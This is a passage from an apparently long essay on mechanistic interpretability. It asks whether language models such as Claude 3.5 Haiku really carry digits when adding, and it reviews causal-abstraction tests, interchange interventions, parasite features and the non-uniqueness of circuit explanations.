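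Suppose a proposed carry variable has an IIA of 0.9. In one possible network, every sum behaves as predicted with nine out of ten partners and fails with the tenth, in no particular pattern. In another, the swap fails only when the source's ones digits add up to exactly 9, perhaps because the state represents a sum of 9 as a carry. Ten of the 100 pairs of ones digits add up to 9, so random sources would again give 0.9. The second network might still add correctly if another pathway made up for the error in normal use. The carry algorithm is a slightly unreliable description of the first network for every sum. For the second network, it is an excellent description of most sums and a false one of the rest. Pîslar and colleagues raise the same worry about a score of 70%, which could come from a mostly successful analysis or a completely misleading one.

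Li and colleagues developed a way to tell such cases apart. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions between them give the predicted outputs, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. In their logic task, a state that they provisionally labelled as the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The label was wrong, but it worked for a large group of inputs, nearly all of which had "A and B" false. When "A and B" is false, the answer to "(A and B) or C" is C, so a state that tracked only C could be mistaken for the final answer.

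Similar patterns appear in larger models. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, read a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by storing the statement's position in the list. This described the model well for the first three positions and the last, but badly for the six in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, a set of directions meant to represent a city's language had an overall IIA of only 14.3%, but about 98% within the group of English-speaking cities and within the group of Spanish-speaking ones. An average can therefore hide groups of inputs for which a description is much more or less accurate than it is overall.

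A description can also score well because it specifies very little. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The description "it computes the total and outputs it" had perfect IIA at every layer, but it doesn't explain how the network adds. More specific descriptions, in which the network first adds two of the numbers and then the third, were only partly accurate in the middle layers. The researchers therefore also report the share of inputs for which a description specifies some intermediate step, and they let different algorithms cover different inputs. On a logic task they designed, one such combination covered 88% of inputs with perfect IIA, while each of its algorithms alone covered less than half.

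### Applying the test to 36+59

Causal abstraction gives both sides of the dispute about Claude's explanation a common standard. A higher-level description is true of a network if researchers can find its variables in the network and change them with the effects it predicts. This test is the same whether the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced belongs to Marr's algorithmic or implementation level. "I added them" passes easily because it has no intermediate variable, whereas "I carried the 1" is true only if researchers can find a variable for the carry and changing it has the predicted effects.

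Claude's statement was also about one sum, 36+59. An average over all two-digit sums is only indirect evidence for it, because a network could carry on some sums and not on others. A direct test would keep 36+59 as the base and use many sources. With 30+47 as the source, the carry changes from 1 to 0, so the network should output 85 if it uses the school method.

The parallel-pathway account makes a different prediction for its own variables. Its size estimate is near 92 for 36+59 and would be near 77 for 30+47. Copying the whole estimate from 30+47 into 36+59 while keeping the final 5 should give 75, the number near 77 that ends in 5. Swapping a carry could not produce that result, because it can only move the answer between 85 and 95. The whole size estimate is therefore a poor candidate for the carried 1, even though it contains enough information to settle the tens digit. To show that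 the model did carry, in a spread-out way, someone would have to find a part of the estimate that depends only on the ones digits. Swapping that part would have to change the answer by exactly ten without disturbing what the 3 and the 5 contribute.

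## Does the carry algorithm describe how language models add?

Researchers have looked for a carried 1 in several language models. They can often read a carry off a model's activations, but so far swapping it between two sums has not reliably changed the answer as the school method predicts. These failures don't necessarily support the parallel-pathway account, because the two accounts predict the same results in many experiments that seem to distinguish them.

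### The two accounts as causal models

For 36+59, the inputs to the carry algorithm are the tens digits, 3 and 5, and the ones digits, 6 and 9. It has three steps:

- carry = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, otherwise 0
- last digit = final digit of the sum of the ones digits
- answer = 10 × (sum of the tens digits + carry) + last digit

The parallel-pathway model has no carry. It has an estimate of the whole sum instead:

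- last digit = final digit of the sum of the ones digits
- estimate = rough size of the first number + rough size of the second
- answer = the number closest to the estimate that ends in the last digit

The last of these steps is a simplification. Ameisen and colleagues describe pathways that reinforce each other at the right answer, but they don't give an exact rule for how the pathways combine.

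The parallel-pathway model gives the true sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. Consecutive numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so such an estimate is closer to the true sum than to any other number with that last digit. For 36+59, an estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. Knowing the size of each number with an error below 2.5 is enough to get an estimate this good.

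The model therefore gets carries right without a variable for them. For example, 36+53 is 89 and 36+54 is 90. On paper, the second sum produces a carry, which turns the 8 into a 9. In the parallel-pathway model, the last digit changes from 9 to 0 and the estimate rises by about 1. The tens digit changes only because 90 is the number ending in 0 that is closest to the new estimate.

Both models get ordinary sums right, so researchers need an intervention to tell them apart. Suppose they could change the 6 to a 0 in the ones column only, without changing the size estimate. In the carry algorithm, 0+9 makes 9 with no carry, so the answer is 89. The parallel-pathway model gives either 89 or 99, whichever is closer to the size estimate. If the estimate is 95, it gives 99, but if the estimate is 92, it gives 89, just like the carry algorithm. Changing the 6 to a 9 instead would distinguish the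 models if the estimate is 92 but not if it is 95.

| Change in the ones column | Carry algorithm | Parallel pathways, estimate 92 | Parallel pathways, estimate 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 6 becomes 0 | 89 | 89 | 99 |
| 6 becomes 9 | 98 | 88 | 98 |

The result of either change alone is hard to interpret without knowing the estimate, but comparing the two results nearly solves this problem. The carry algorithm predicts 89 for the 0 and 98 for the 9. The parallel-pathway model gives 89 only if the estimate is below 94, and 98 only if it is above 93, so it matches the carry algorithm on both tests only if the estimate is between 93 and 94.

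### Suppressing parts of Claude's circuit

Ameisen and colleagues intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku while it was adding 36 and 59, suppressing features instead of swapping in another digit. They set a group of features to the negative of its usual value and recorded the effect on later features and the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. When they suppressed those for a number ending in 9, it answered 91.

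We can't explain the 98 by saying that the model added the remaining 9 to itself to make 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have left 6+6 and produced 92, but it did not. Ameisen and colleagues point out this failure and advise against reading much into the digits. Suppression puts the network in a state that no ordinary sum produces, so neither causal model predicts which digit should replace the missing one.

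The two answers favour neither account, because both accounts can explain the tens digits given the last digits that appeared. In the carry algorithm, a 9 gives a final 8 only when added to another 9, and a 6 gives a final 1 only when added to a 5. Both sums carry, so the answers should be 98 and 91. The parallel-pathway model also gives 98 and 91 if its estimate is between 93 and 96. That range is slightly above the "near 92" in the researchers' label, but the label is only approximate.

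The effects inside the network are more informative. Suppressing the ones-digit features of either number shut down the whole last-digit pathway but left the size pathway mostly intact, including the features for a sum near 92. In the carry algorithm, the ones digits affect the tens through the carry, so suppressing them should disturb whatever determines the tens digit. This result favours the parallel-pathway account but isn't conclusive, because "mostly intact" allows for a small effect and the model might work out a carry from features that the researchers didn't suppress. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough sizes did not affect the last-digit pathway. Both accounts predict this, since the last digit of a sum never depends on the tens.

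Suppressing the lookup features for 6 and 9 spread the model's answer over a range of 5. If the model had used the school method and lost only the last digit, it would still have had the tens digit, and its answer could have been any of the ten numbers from 90 to 99. The narrower range suggests that the remaining signal was more precise than a tens digit. That signal is also about as precise as an estimate must be for the nearest-number rule to work. This is probably the best evidence from these interventions for the parallel-pathway account, although it comes from a single sum.

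### Heuristics, clocks and digit circuits

Researchers had already found similar components in other models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, which anyone can download and alter. They located the attention heads and MLPs that matter for arithmetic and replaced the activity of everything else with its average. On their measure, the heads and MLPs they kept accounted for 96% of performance in Llama 3 8B. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

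Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range slightly more likely as answers. Many small increases like this add up, and the correct answer becomes the most likely because it fits more of the patterns than any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both a robust algorithm and memorisation. The heuristics were already the main mechanism early in training, so they don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

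This resembles the parallel-pathway account, in which a range and a last digit together determine the answer, but it doesn't rule out carrying. A neuron that is active whenever the ones digits add up to 10 or more would count as another heuristic. The labels are also fairly loose, because Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the sums that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the sums the heuristic covers. They could label 91% of the most important neurons this way, but a labelled neuron may also do other things.

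Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how models represent the numbers themselves. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In each model, the activity for a number lies close to a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles of different periods. The line tracks the number's size. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so 6, 16 and 36 all share a position on the circle of period 10. In symbols, the activity for a number a is roughly a fixed linear combination of

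a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating around these circles, like the hand of a clock. On a clock with ten hours, moving forward 9 hours from 6 ends at 5. This gives the last digit of the answer, but the clock doesn't record that the hand passed the top, which is the information a carry would preserve. The tens digit comes from the circle with 100 positions, where 36 and 59 make 95, and from the straight line. Together, these serve as the size estimate.

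To check that the models actually use the helix, the researchers ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activity for that number with the helix fitted to the right one. At the best layer in GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activity on the right number. A polynomial curve raised it by only 3.09. They also found a helix for the sum at the position where the model gives its answer. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together, and the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the sum.

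Kantamneni and Tegmark did not look for a carry variable, and a network could still compute one in the MLPs that combine the helices, but their description reproduces much of the models' behaviour without one. GPT-J, which they analysed in most detail, got only 80.5% of the sums right. Llama 3.1 8B got 98%, and it also represents the inputs and the sum as helices. Ameisen and colleagues regard Claude's pathways as high- and low-precision versions of the same clock method, but add that some important features, such as those for numbers starting with 9 or 95, don't fit the description in terms of circles.

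By contrast, in *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and units of the answer. They gave models sums of three-digit numbers and looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column, such as 7 and 1 in the units. Then they replaced one group's activity in one sum (the base) with its activity in another (the source). In their example, the base is 347 + 231 = 578 and the source is 261 + 512 = 773. Replacing only the activity of the units neurons should give 573, with the first two digits from the base and the last from the source.

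In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units neurons changed the answer in exactly this way for 51% of the sums, compared with 33% for the tens neurons and 68.5% for the hundreds neurons. When a swap didn't work fully, it still usually raised the probability of the intended answer and had little effect on the other digits. But the groups together contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer on average, so they are much less specific than the 200 neurons per layer that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

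The digit circuits and the heuristics may be two descriptions of the same neurons. Among the most selective neurons in each group, Baeumel and colleagues found one in the units group that responds to even results and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999. They describe this comparison as preliminary. If it holds up, the neurons for a size range are partly neurons for a leading digit, and estimating a sum is harder to distinguish from working out its first digit.

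### Searching for the carry

Baeumel and colleagues used only sums without carries in their main experiments, but they also tested whether the units neurons in Llama 3 8B pass on a carry. The base was again 347+231=578, and the source was 347+415=762, where the units add up to 12. After the swap, the answer should be 582 if the units neurons pass on the carry and 572 if they don't. Over 200 such pairs, the answer without the carry gained far more probability. The same happened when they swapped the tens neurons and looked for a carry into the hundreds.

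Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the model probably handles carries somewhere else. This is consistent with the carry algorithm, because in its causal graph the carry and the last digit both depend on the ones digits but not on each other. If the units neurons hold only the finished last digit, swapping them should leave the carry unchanged and give 572. The nearest-number rule fits this example less well, because an accurate estimate of 578 is 4 away from 582 and 6 away from 572, so the rule would give 582. The result best fits a model with a separate circuit for each digit, each of which gets any carry it needs without relying on the neurons for the digit to its right.

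Mueller and colleagues searched for the carry variable directly. They tried five ways of choosing which part of the activations to swap, at the final position of the prompt and at the second number. The simplest swapped all the activations at one position. Three others swapped only selected neurons, principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) or features from a sparse autoencoder, which is related to the CLT. The fifth was DAS, which learns the directions that make the carry algorithm fit best. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

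| What was swapped | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at one position | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Selected neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Directions learned by DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |

Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma results no better than chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. DAS can do much better when there is a variable to find. On multiple-choice questions, it located the variable for the correct option's position in Llama with an average accuracy of 77% and a best of 91%.

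Even Llama's 65% probably overstates the evidence for a carry. On the half of the test pairs where only the carry differs, such as 17+75 and 11+71, DAS seemed to find a carry in the middle layers, at the last position of the prompt. Mueller and colleagues warn that it had probably found the tens digit of the answer instead, because replacing the 9 in 92 with the 8 in 82 has the same effect as removing the carry. The search failed completely on random pairs, where the two changes can give different answers. For example, with 17+25 as the base and 30+47 as the source, replacing the answer's tens digit should give 72, while the carry algorithm predicts 32.

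A swap that replaced only the tens digit of the answer would be right on every pair where just the carry differs. It would nearly always be wrong on random pairs, because it would match the carry algorithm only when the tens digits in both addition problems happened to add up to the same total. By a rough calculation, its overall score would be slightly above 50%, even though no carry variable is involved. This could account for most of Llama's apparent success.

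Dalton (2026) found a similar result in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, which tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at different stages of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The sums had two, four or six digits, and the model usually wrote out its working. At the end of the prompt, probes could identify the carry into a column 71% of the time at an early stage and 74% at the end of training, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. This is fairly weak evidence that the carry information is present at that point in the prompt.

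None of Dalton's attempts to control the carry worked reliably. Pushing the activity along the direction the probe had found made no more difference than pushing it in random directions. For DAS and for direct swaps of activations, Dalton used pairs of sums in which changing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. DAS produced the predicted answer for 1.6% of 64 test pairs at the early stage and 12.5% at the end, even though it swapped about half of the available dimensions. Directly swapping the activations for the eight tokens before the relevant step never produced the predicted answer.

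Dalton cautions that these failures don't show that the model has no carry. The model might spread the carry over many tokens and layers, or represent it in a form that linear directions can't isolate. The searches might also have covered the wrong places or been poorly trained, or the carry might be the wrong variable to look for. The results don't show which explanation is right. Mueller and colleagues likewise note that their own search might have missed a carry in a non-linear form.

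Dalton's swaps may also have failed because a model that writes out its working often includes the carry in the text, so later steps can read it again even if the swap has changed the activity at one point. Dalton found some evidence of this by preventing the fully trained model from attending to particular steps. Hiding the step that used a carry did about as much damage as hiding a random step. Hiding it together with the step that produced the carry did more damage than hiding a random pair, though some of the damage was to other digits. "I carried the 1" is therefore easier to defend when the model has written the carry down than when it has answered in one word.

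### Tokens, number length and newer models

Whether a model needs something like a carry also depends on how it splits numbers into tokens. The Llama 3 models treat a number of up to three digits as one token, so they have to compute all the digits of a short answer at once. Gemma 2 reads and writes one digit at a time, starting from the left. To answer 36+59, it must write the 9 before the 5. On paper the order is reversed, because the tens digit depends on the ones column. Gemma 2 can leave the last digit for later, but it has to compute whether the ones digits add up to ten or more before it writes the first. Mueller and colleagues suggest that tokenisation explains the difference between their Llama and Gemma results.

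Baeumel and colleagues looked for digit circuits in Gemma 2 9B just before it writes the hundreds digit. They found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that mostly disappears after a few layers, and none for the units. They suggest that the tens neurons may check for a carry into the hundreds, which fits earlier evidence that models work out only one digit beyond the one they are about to write. Looking one digit ahead is usually enough, but not always. In 347+258, the tens add up to 9, so the tens alone don't determine whether the answer starts with 5 or 6. That depends on whether the units produce a carry.

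This difficulty grows with the length of the numbers. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied it in Qwen3-4B, a more recent model that also writes single digits. They asked it to add three ten-digit numbers and examined its final layer as it wrote each digit. They propose that the model keeps a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, then

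carry potential = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

For the tens digit of 36+59, the carry potential is 15/10, or 1.5, which rounds down to a carry of 1. If the model's version of this quantity is slightly noisy, the model should make most of its mistakes when the true value is close to a whole number. A potential of 0.99 gives no carry and 1.01 gives a carry of 1, so a small error can change the carry near 1 but not at 1.5. Wen and colleagues found that off-by-one digit errors were common near whole numbers and rare halfway between them, and that noise of about 0.05 fitted the data well.

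The carry potential resembles Rumelhart and McClelland's earlier suggestion that a network could have the functional equivalent of half a logogen. It is an estimate of size, like the one in the parallel-pathway account, but it covers only the columns to the right, so it functions much more like a carry than an estimate of the whole sum does. If Claude had a quantity like this when it added 36 and 59, its explanation would be a reasonable approximation.

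The evidence that Qwen contains the carry potential is stronger than the evidence that it uses it. Wen and colleagues could read the carry from the final layer with 97% accuracy. They also moved the activity from the region typical of a correct 4 with a carry of 1 towards the region typical of a correct 5 with a carry of 2. The model's answer changed from 4 to 5, more easily when the activity started near the boundary. But the two regions differ in the output digit as well as the carry, and by the final layer the model has nearly finished choosing its output. The intervention may therefore have changed the digit directly rather than through the carry. Mueller and colleagues found the same ambiguity in Llama. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not traced the whole circuit.

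These models are also far from applying the school method reliably to longer sums. In Dalton's tests, Olmo got at least 97.7% of two-digit sums right at every stage of post-training, but only 60% to 73% of six-digit sums. A person who carries correctly needs more steps for a longer sum, but each step is just as easy. The number of carries was also a poor predictor of difficulty. Olmo did best on sums where a carry runs through every column, getting 96.8% to 100% right. It did worst, at 66% to 74%, on sums whose digits look like they will produce a long chain of carries but don't.

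Dalton also asked the model to write its answers from right to left. This should suit a model that uses the school method, which produces the ones digit first. But accuracy fell from 86% to 57% for the fully trained model, and from 82% to 23% at the earliest stage. The comparison is imperfect because the two conditions used different sums and because backwards numbers are an unfamiliar format. Still, the results give no sign that the model calculates from right to left internally.

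None of these studies covers the largest current models, which may add differently. Transformers can learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained only to multiply, on problems that include pairs of four-digit numbers. With a space before each digit of the answer, the model learned to use the position of the space to represent the carry into the next digit. The paper also cites work by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez, who identified carry circuits in small models trained on addition. According to the paper, these findings don't conflict with the results from large language models, because nothing in the large models' training data forced them to learn a systematic carry.

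## If several algorithms fit the same network, is any of them the true one?

Whether a network carries a 1 depends on an alignment map, which translates the network's activity into the variables of the school method. The investigator chooses the map and, with enough freedom in that choice, could find a carried 1 almost anywhere. Long before today's language models, philosophers had a very similar argument about what makes it true that a physical object runs a program.

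### Programs in rocks and walls

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every finite automaton, a simple kind of program that moves through a fixed set of states. A rock changes slightly all the time, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If a program goes through state A, then B, then A again, we can label the rock's condition "A" during the first second, "B" during the next and "A" during the third. Under these labels, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. John Searle similarly claimed that some pattern in the movement of a wall's molecules must have the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time.

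By this standard, a rock can add 36 and 59 by carrying, because we can label three of its successive states "6+9=15", "carry the 1" and "3+5+1=9".

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that these labels cover only what actually happened, whereas a program also specifies what would have happened in other circumstances. If the sum had been 30+47, the rock would have had to enter a state labelled "no carry", and nothing about the rock ensures that. This requirement isn't enough by itself, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it for a simple automaton, so Chalmers also required the program's states to have parts, each matched to a separate part of the object. To count as doing the addition, the rock would need one part for the carry and another for the last digit.

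Causal abstraction seems to impose both of Chalmers's requirements. An interchange intervention tests what would have happened with a different carry, and the alignment map assigns each variable its own part of the network. But researchers no longer require each part to be a group of neurons. They let the map first mix a layer's activations into new coordinates, which brings the problem back.

### How any algorithm can fit any network

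DAS restricts the map to a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* asks what happens if the map can be any function at all, however contorted, as long as it can be undone. It proves that any algorithm then fits any network perfectly on interchange interventions, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different internal states.
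- At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with something left over in each layer.
- The network gets the task right.

These are fairly weak assumptions. The paper proves that transformers almost certainly meet the second one before training, if we ignore rounding. The fourth excludes some algorithms. For example, starting at 36 and counting up 59 times takes 59 steps in a row, which wouldn't fit into a network with 32 layers. The carry algorithm needs only a few steps, so it fits easily.

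The swap between 17+25 and 30+47 shows how the proof works. Every sum produces a different internal state, so a complicated enough map can identify the sum from the state. The map puts that sum's carry in one coordinate and everything else about the state in the others. We then combine the carry of 0 from 30+47 with the other coordinates from 17+25. No actual sum produces this combination, so whoever builds the map can choose which network state it translates back into. They choose one that makes the network answer 32, as the school method predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

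If the two sums have the same carry, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual answer, which is correct by the fifth assumption. The builder repeats this for every combination, layer by layer, until the network and the algorithm give the same answer for every swap. But the map now does the carrying, so the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and have some state available for each answer.

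A map like this might exist without anyone being able to find it, so the researchers tried to learn such maps from examples, using reversible neural networks. In one task, a small three-layer network received two pairs of vectors and had to determine whether the pairs were either both matching or both mismatched. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, its IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two intermediate results are no longer stored separately there. With non-linear maps, its IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA above 80% even on an untrained network with random connections.

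The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths). The models read about two people, say Juana and Kristi, followed by a sentence in which Kristi gives something to somebody, and had to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly both before and after that point. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to a perfect fit only when it was fully trained.

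An untrained model has no method for working out who received the mango, so a perfect score on an untrained model can't be evidence of a method. The same problem applies to the defence that "I carried the 1" is just a higher-level description of what Claude 3.5 Haiku did. If Claude meets the five assumptions on two-digit sums, there is one map under which it carries, another under which it adds in binary, and another under which it adds the tens before the ones. The defence is informative about Claude only if whoever makes it also specifies which maps are allowed and gives a reason that doesn't depend on the result.

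### A carry that the model doesn't use

The proof doesn't apply if the maps have to be linear. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that linear maps can also produce a convincing imitation of a variable.

They begin with a thought experiment. An ordinary English language model writes "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", because both subjects are singular. Some direction in its activity controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They then add a neuron whose value is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's output doesn't change.

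Suppose an investigator claims that the model uses gender to choose the verb, with "is" for men and "are" for women. To test this, they take a base sentence about the man and replace its activity along a direction v with the activity from a source sentence about the woman. The direction v is at 45 degrees to both the gender neuron, which has no effect on the output, and the direction that controls the verb. The two sentences differ by 2 on the gender neuron and, in the simplest case, not at all on the verb direction, so they differ by 2/√2, or √2, along v. The swap therefore adds √2 times v to the base, which moves it by 1 on the gender neuron and by 1 on the verb direction. The first change does nothing, but the second can be enough to change "is" to "are". The swap has then made gender control the verb, although the two are unconnected in the original model.

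Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines one direction that tells inputs apart with another that changes the output, although the model doesn't use the first to set the second. With a rotation, a swap has to read and write along the same direction. A more general linear map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

new activity = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base) w

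The only restriction is that r·w = 1. When the two original directions are at right angles, the investigator can take r to be the direction that distinguishes the inputs, and w to be r plus a multiple of the direction that changes the output. Any multiple satisfies the restriction, but it must be large enough that a swap between the two kinds of input changes the output, and small enough that the slight differences between inputs of the same kind have no effect. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a multiple exists whenever the two kinds of input form tight enough clusters with a wide enough gap between them. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, since a rotation can't amplify the difference.

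Their main example is the carry in two-digit addition. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 99.1% of these sums right, and examined the last token of the prompt. Mueller and colleagues had been unable to find a convincing carry there with rotations. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies a general linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates. The intervention swaps one of those two. They trained the map on 34,400 pairs of sums that the model solves correctly and tested it on 1,000 others. In one of their examples, the base is 27+64=91 and the source is 18+11=29. The source has no carry, so the school method predicts 81 after the swap, whereas copying the source's tens digit would give 21.

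The swaps worked with this map, but that wasn't enough to show that Llama carries. Because the map uses only two coordinates, Sutter and colleagues could draw them as a plane and check what each part of it does. At layer 20, where the map worked best, they moved sums from the test set to points all over the plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry formed one cluster and sums without a carry another, separated along one diagonal. The answer went up or down by 10 at places along the other diagonal. Both clusters were in the region between those places, where the answer stays the same. Moving a sum from one cluster to the other therefore didn't change its tens digit, even though it should have if the model used this difference between the clusters as its carry. They compared this with the same kind of plot for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, a variable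 that a model does use. There, each cluster was inside the region that produces the matching verb form.

They then removed the whole plane from the model's activity. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. A model that depended on this plane for its carries should have done much worse. But models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the test isn't conclusive.

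The most persuasive check changes the size of the carry. Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make a carry add or subtract each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every version worked on at least 96.6% of swaps. Nobody thinks Llama adds 7 to its answer whenever the ones digits overflow. If the search can find that variable as easily as a carry of 10, then finding a carry of 10 is very weak evidence that Llama uses it. The check doesn't show that Llama has no carry, because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, the model could represent one in a non-linear form.

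Suppose researchers found a part of Claude's activity that depends only on the ones digits, and swapping it changed the answer by ten. It could still be a parasite feature, so they would also have to show that Claude uses it when nobody is intervening.

An earlier dispute concerned a narrower version of the problem. According to Sutter and colleagues, Aleksandar Makelov and others described "interpretability illusions" in 2024. These combine a direction that the rest of the network ignores with one that is dormant on ordinary inputs but affects the output when activated. Makelov's group argued that a swap along such a combination misrepresents the model. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that a real variable may well lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions is not a fault in itself. Atticus Geiger, one of the main developers of causal abstraction, is an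 author of both the original paper and the reply. A parasite feature needs neither kind of direction. Both of its parts can be active and useful for something else, so Wu's reply doesn't cover it. It is misleading because the map adds the connection between the two parts.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

A parasite feature is a false explanation that passes a test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* how many explanations can pass at the same time. They worked with networks small enough to search very thoroughly. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

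XOR is also part of binary addition. When we add two binary digits, XOR gives the last digit of the sum, and "A and B" gives the carry. We can write XOR as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", which computes the carry as an intermediate step, or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", which doesn't. So it makes sense to ask whether even this tiny network computes a carry.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning each of its neurons a logical operation that fitted the neuron's activity. Circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations. The researchers also started with two formulas for XOR and searched the network for places where the formulas' intermediate steps passed the interchange test. Both formulas passed with a perfect IIA, in a total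 of 159 places.

An explanation can fail to be unique in four ways. Several circuits can produce the behaviour, one circuit can have several interpretations, several algorithms can pass the interchange test, and one algorithm can pass it in several places in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such place, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

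These examples probably exaggerate the problem for addition. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from a little added noise), so two formulas could disagree on only a few swaps. Adding two numbers below 100 has 10,000 possible inputs, and the carry algorithm and the parallel-pathway account predict different answers for many of the possible interventions. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several logical operations at once, up to about four, and a language model has to learn far more. But Méloux and colleagues note that nobody has shown the problem goes away in large models.

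### Different circuits, same computation

Some of this variety may be harmless, because two circuit diagrams can differ without describing different methods. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In their copying task, a model that has seen a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C again should write D. They used common tokens in some runs and rarer ones in others. They extracted 75 circuits with an automated method that removes a connection if replacing its signal barely changes the output.

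The circuits looked different, but the evidence suggests that the models copy rare and common words by the same method. In the largest model, even two runs on tokens of similar frequency shared only about 39% of their combined connections. But when the researchers took connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range and added them to the connections common to all the circuits, the added connections helped with other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

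Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method returns one of many equivalent circuits. A second attribution graph for 36+59 could therefore have different features without contradicting the first. But the two accounts of Claude's addition are not equivalent, because some interventions should produce different answers depending on which account is correct.

### What a finite number of experiments can establish

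Where two accounts do make different predictions, experiments should be able to separate them. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out when this is possible and how many interventions it takes. They imagine all the mechanisms a system could have and find the one closest to the real mechanism that would make the claim false. The distance D* between the two is the amount of evidence that each trial provides, on average, if the experiment is as well designed as the available access allows. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, it takes on average at least

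log(1/α) / D*

trials to establish the claim with a probability of error of at most α. For a 5% risk of error, log(1/α) is about 3, so if each trial provides 0.01 units of evidence, the experiment needs at least 300 trials.

D* depends on what the experimenter can see and change. He and colleagues built two small systems with different internal structures that always give the same output for the same input after a certain delay. D* is zero if the experimenter sees only the inputs and the outputs at that delay. When the researchers also recorded a single internal unit, about 17 trials were enough to tell the systems apart with odds of 20 to 1. This qualifies the XOR results, because explanations that tie on one test may not tie on another. A tie therefore doesn't show that there is no fact about which explanation is right.

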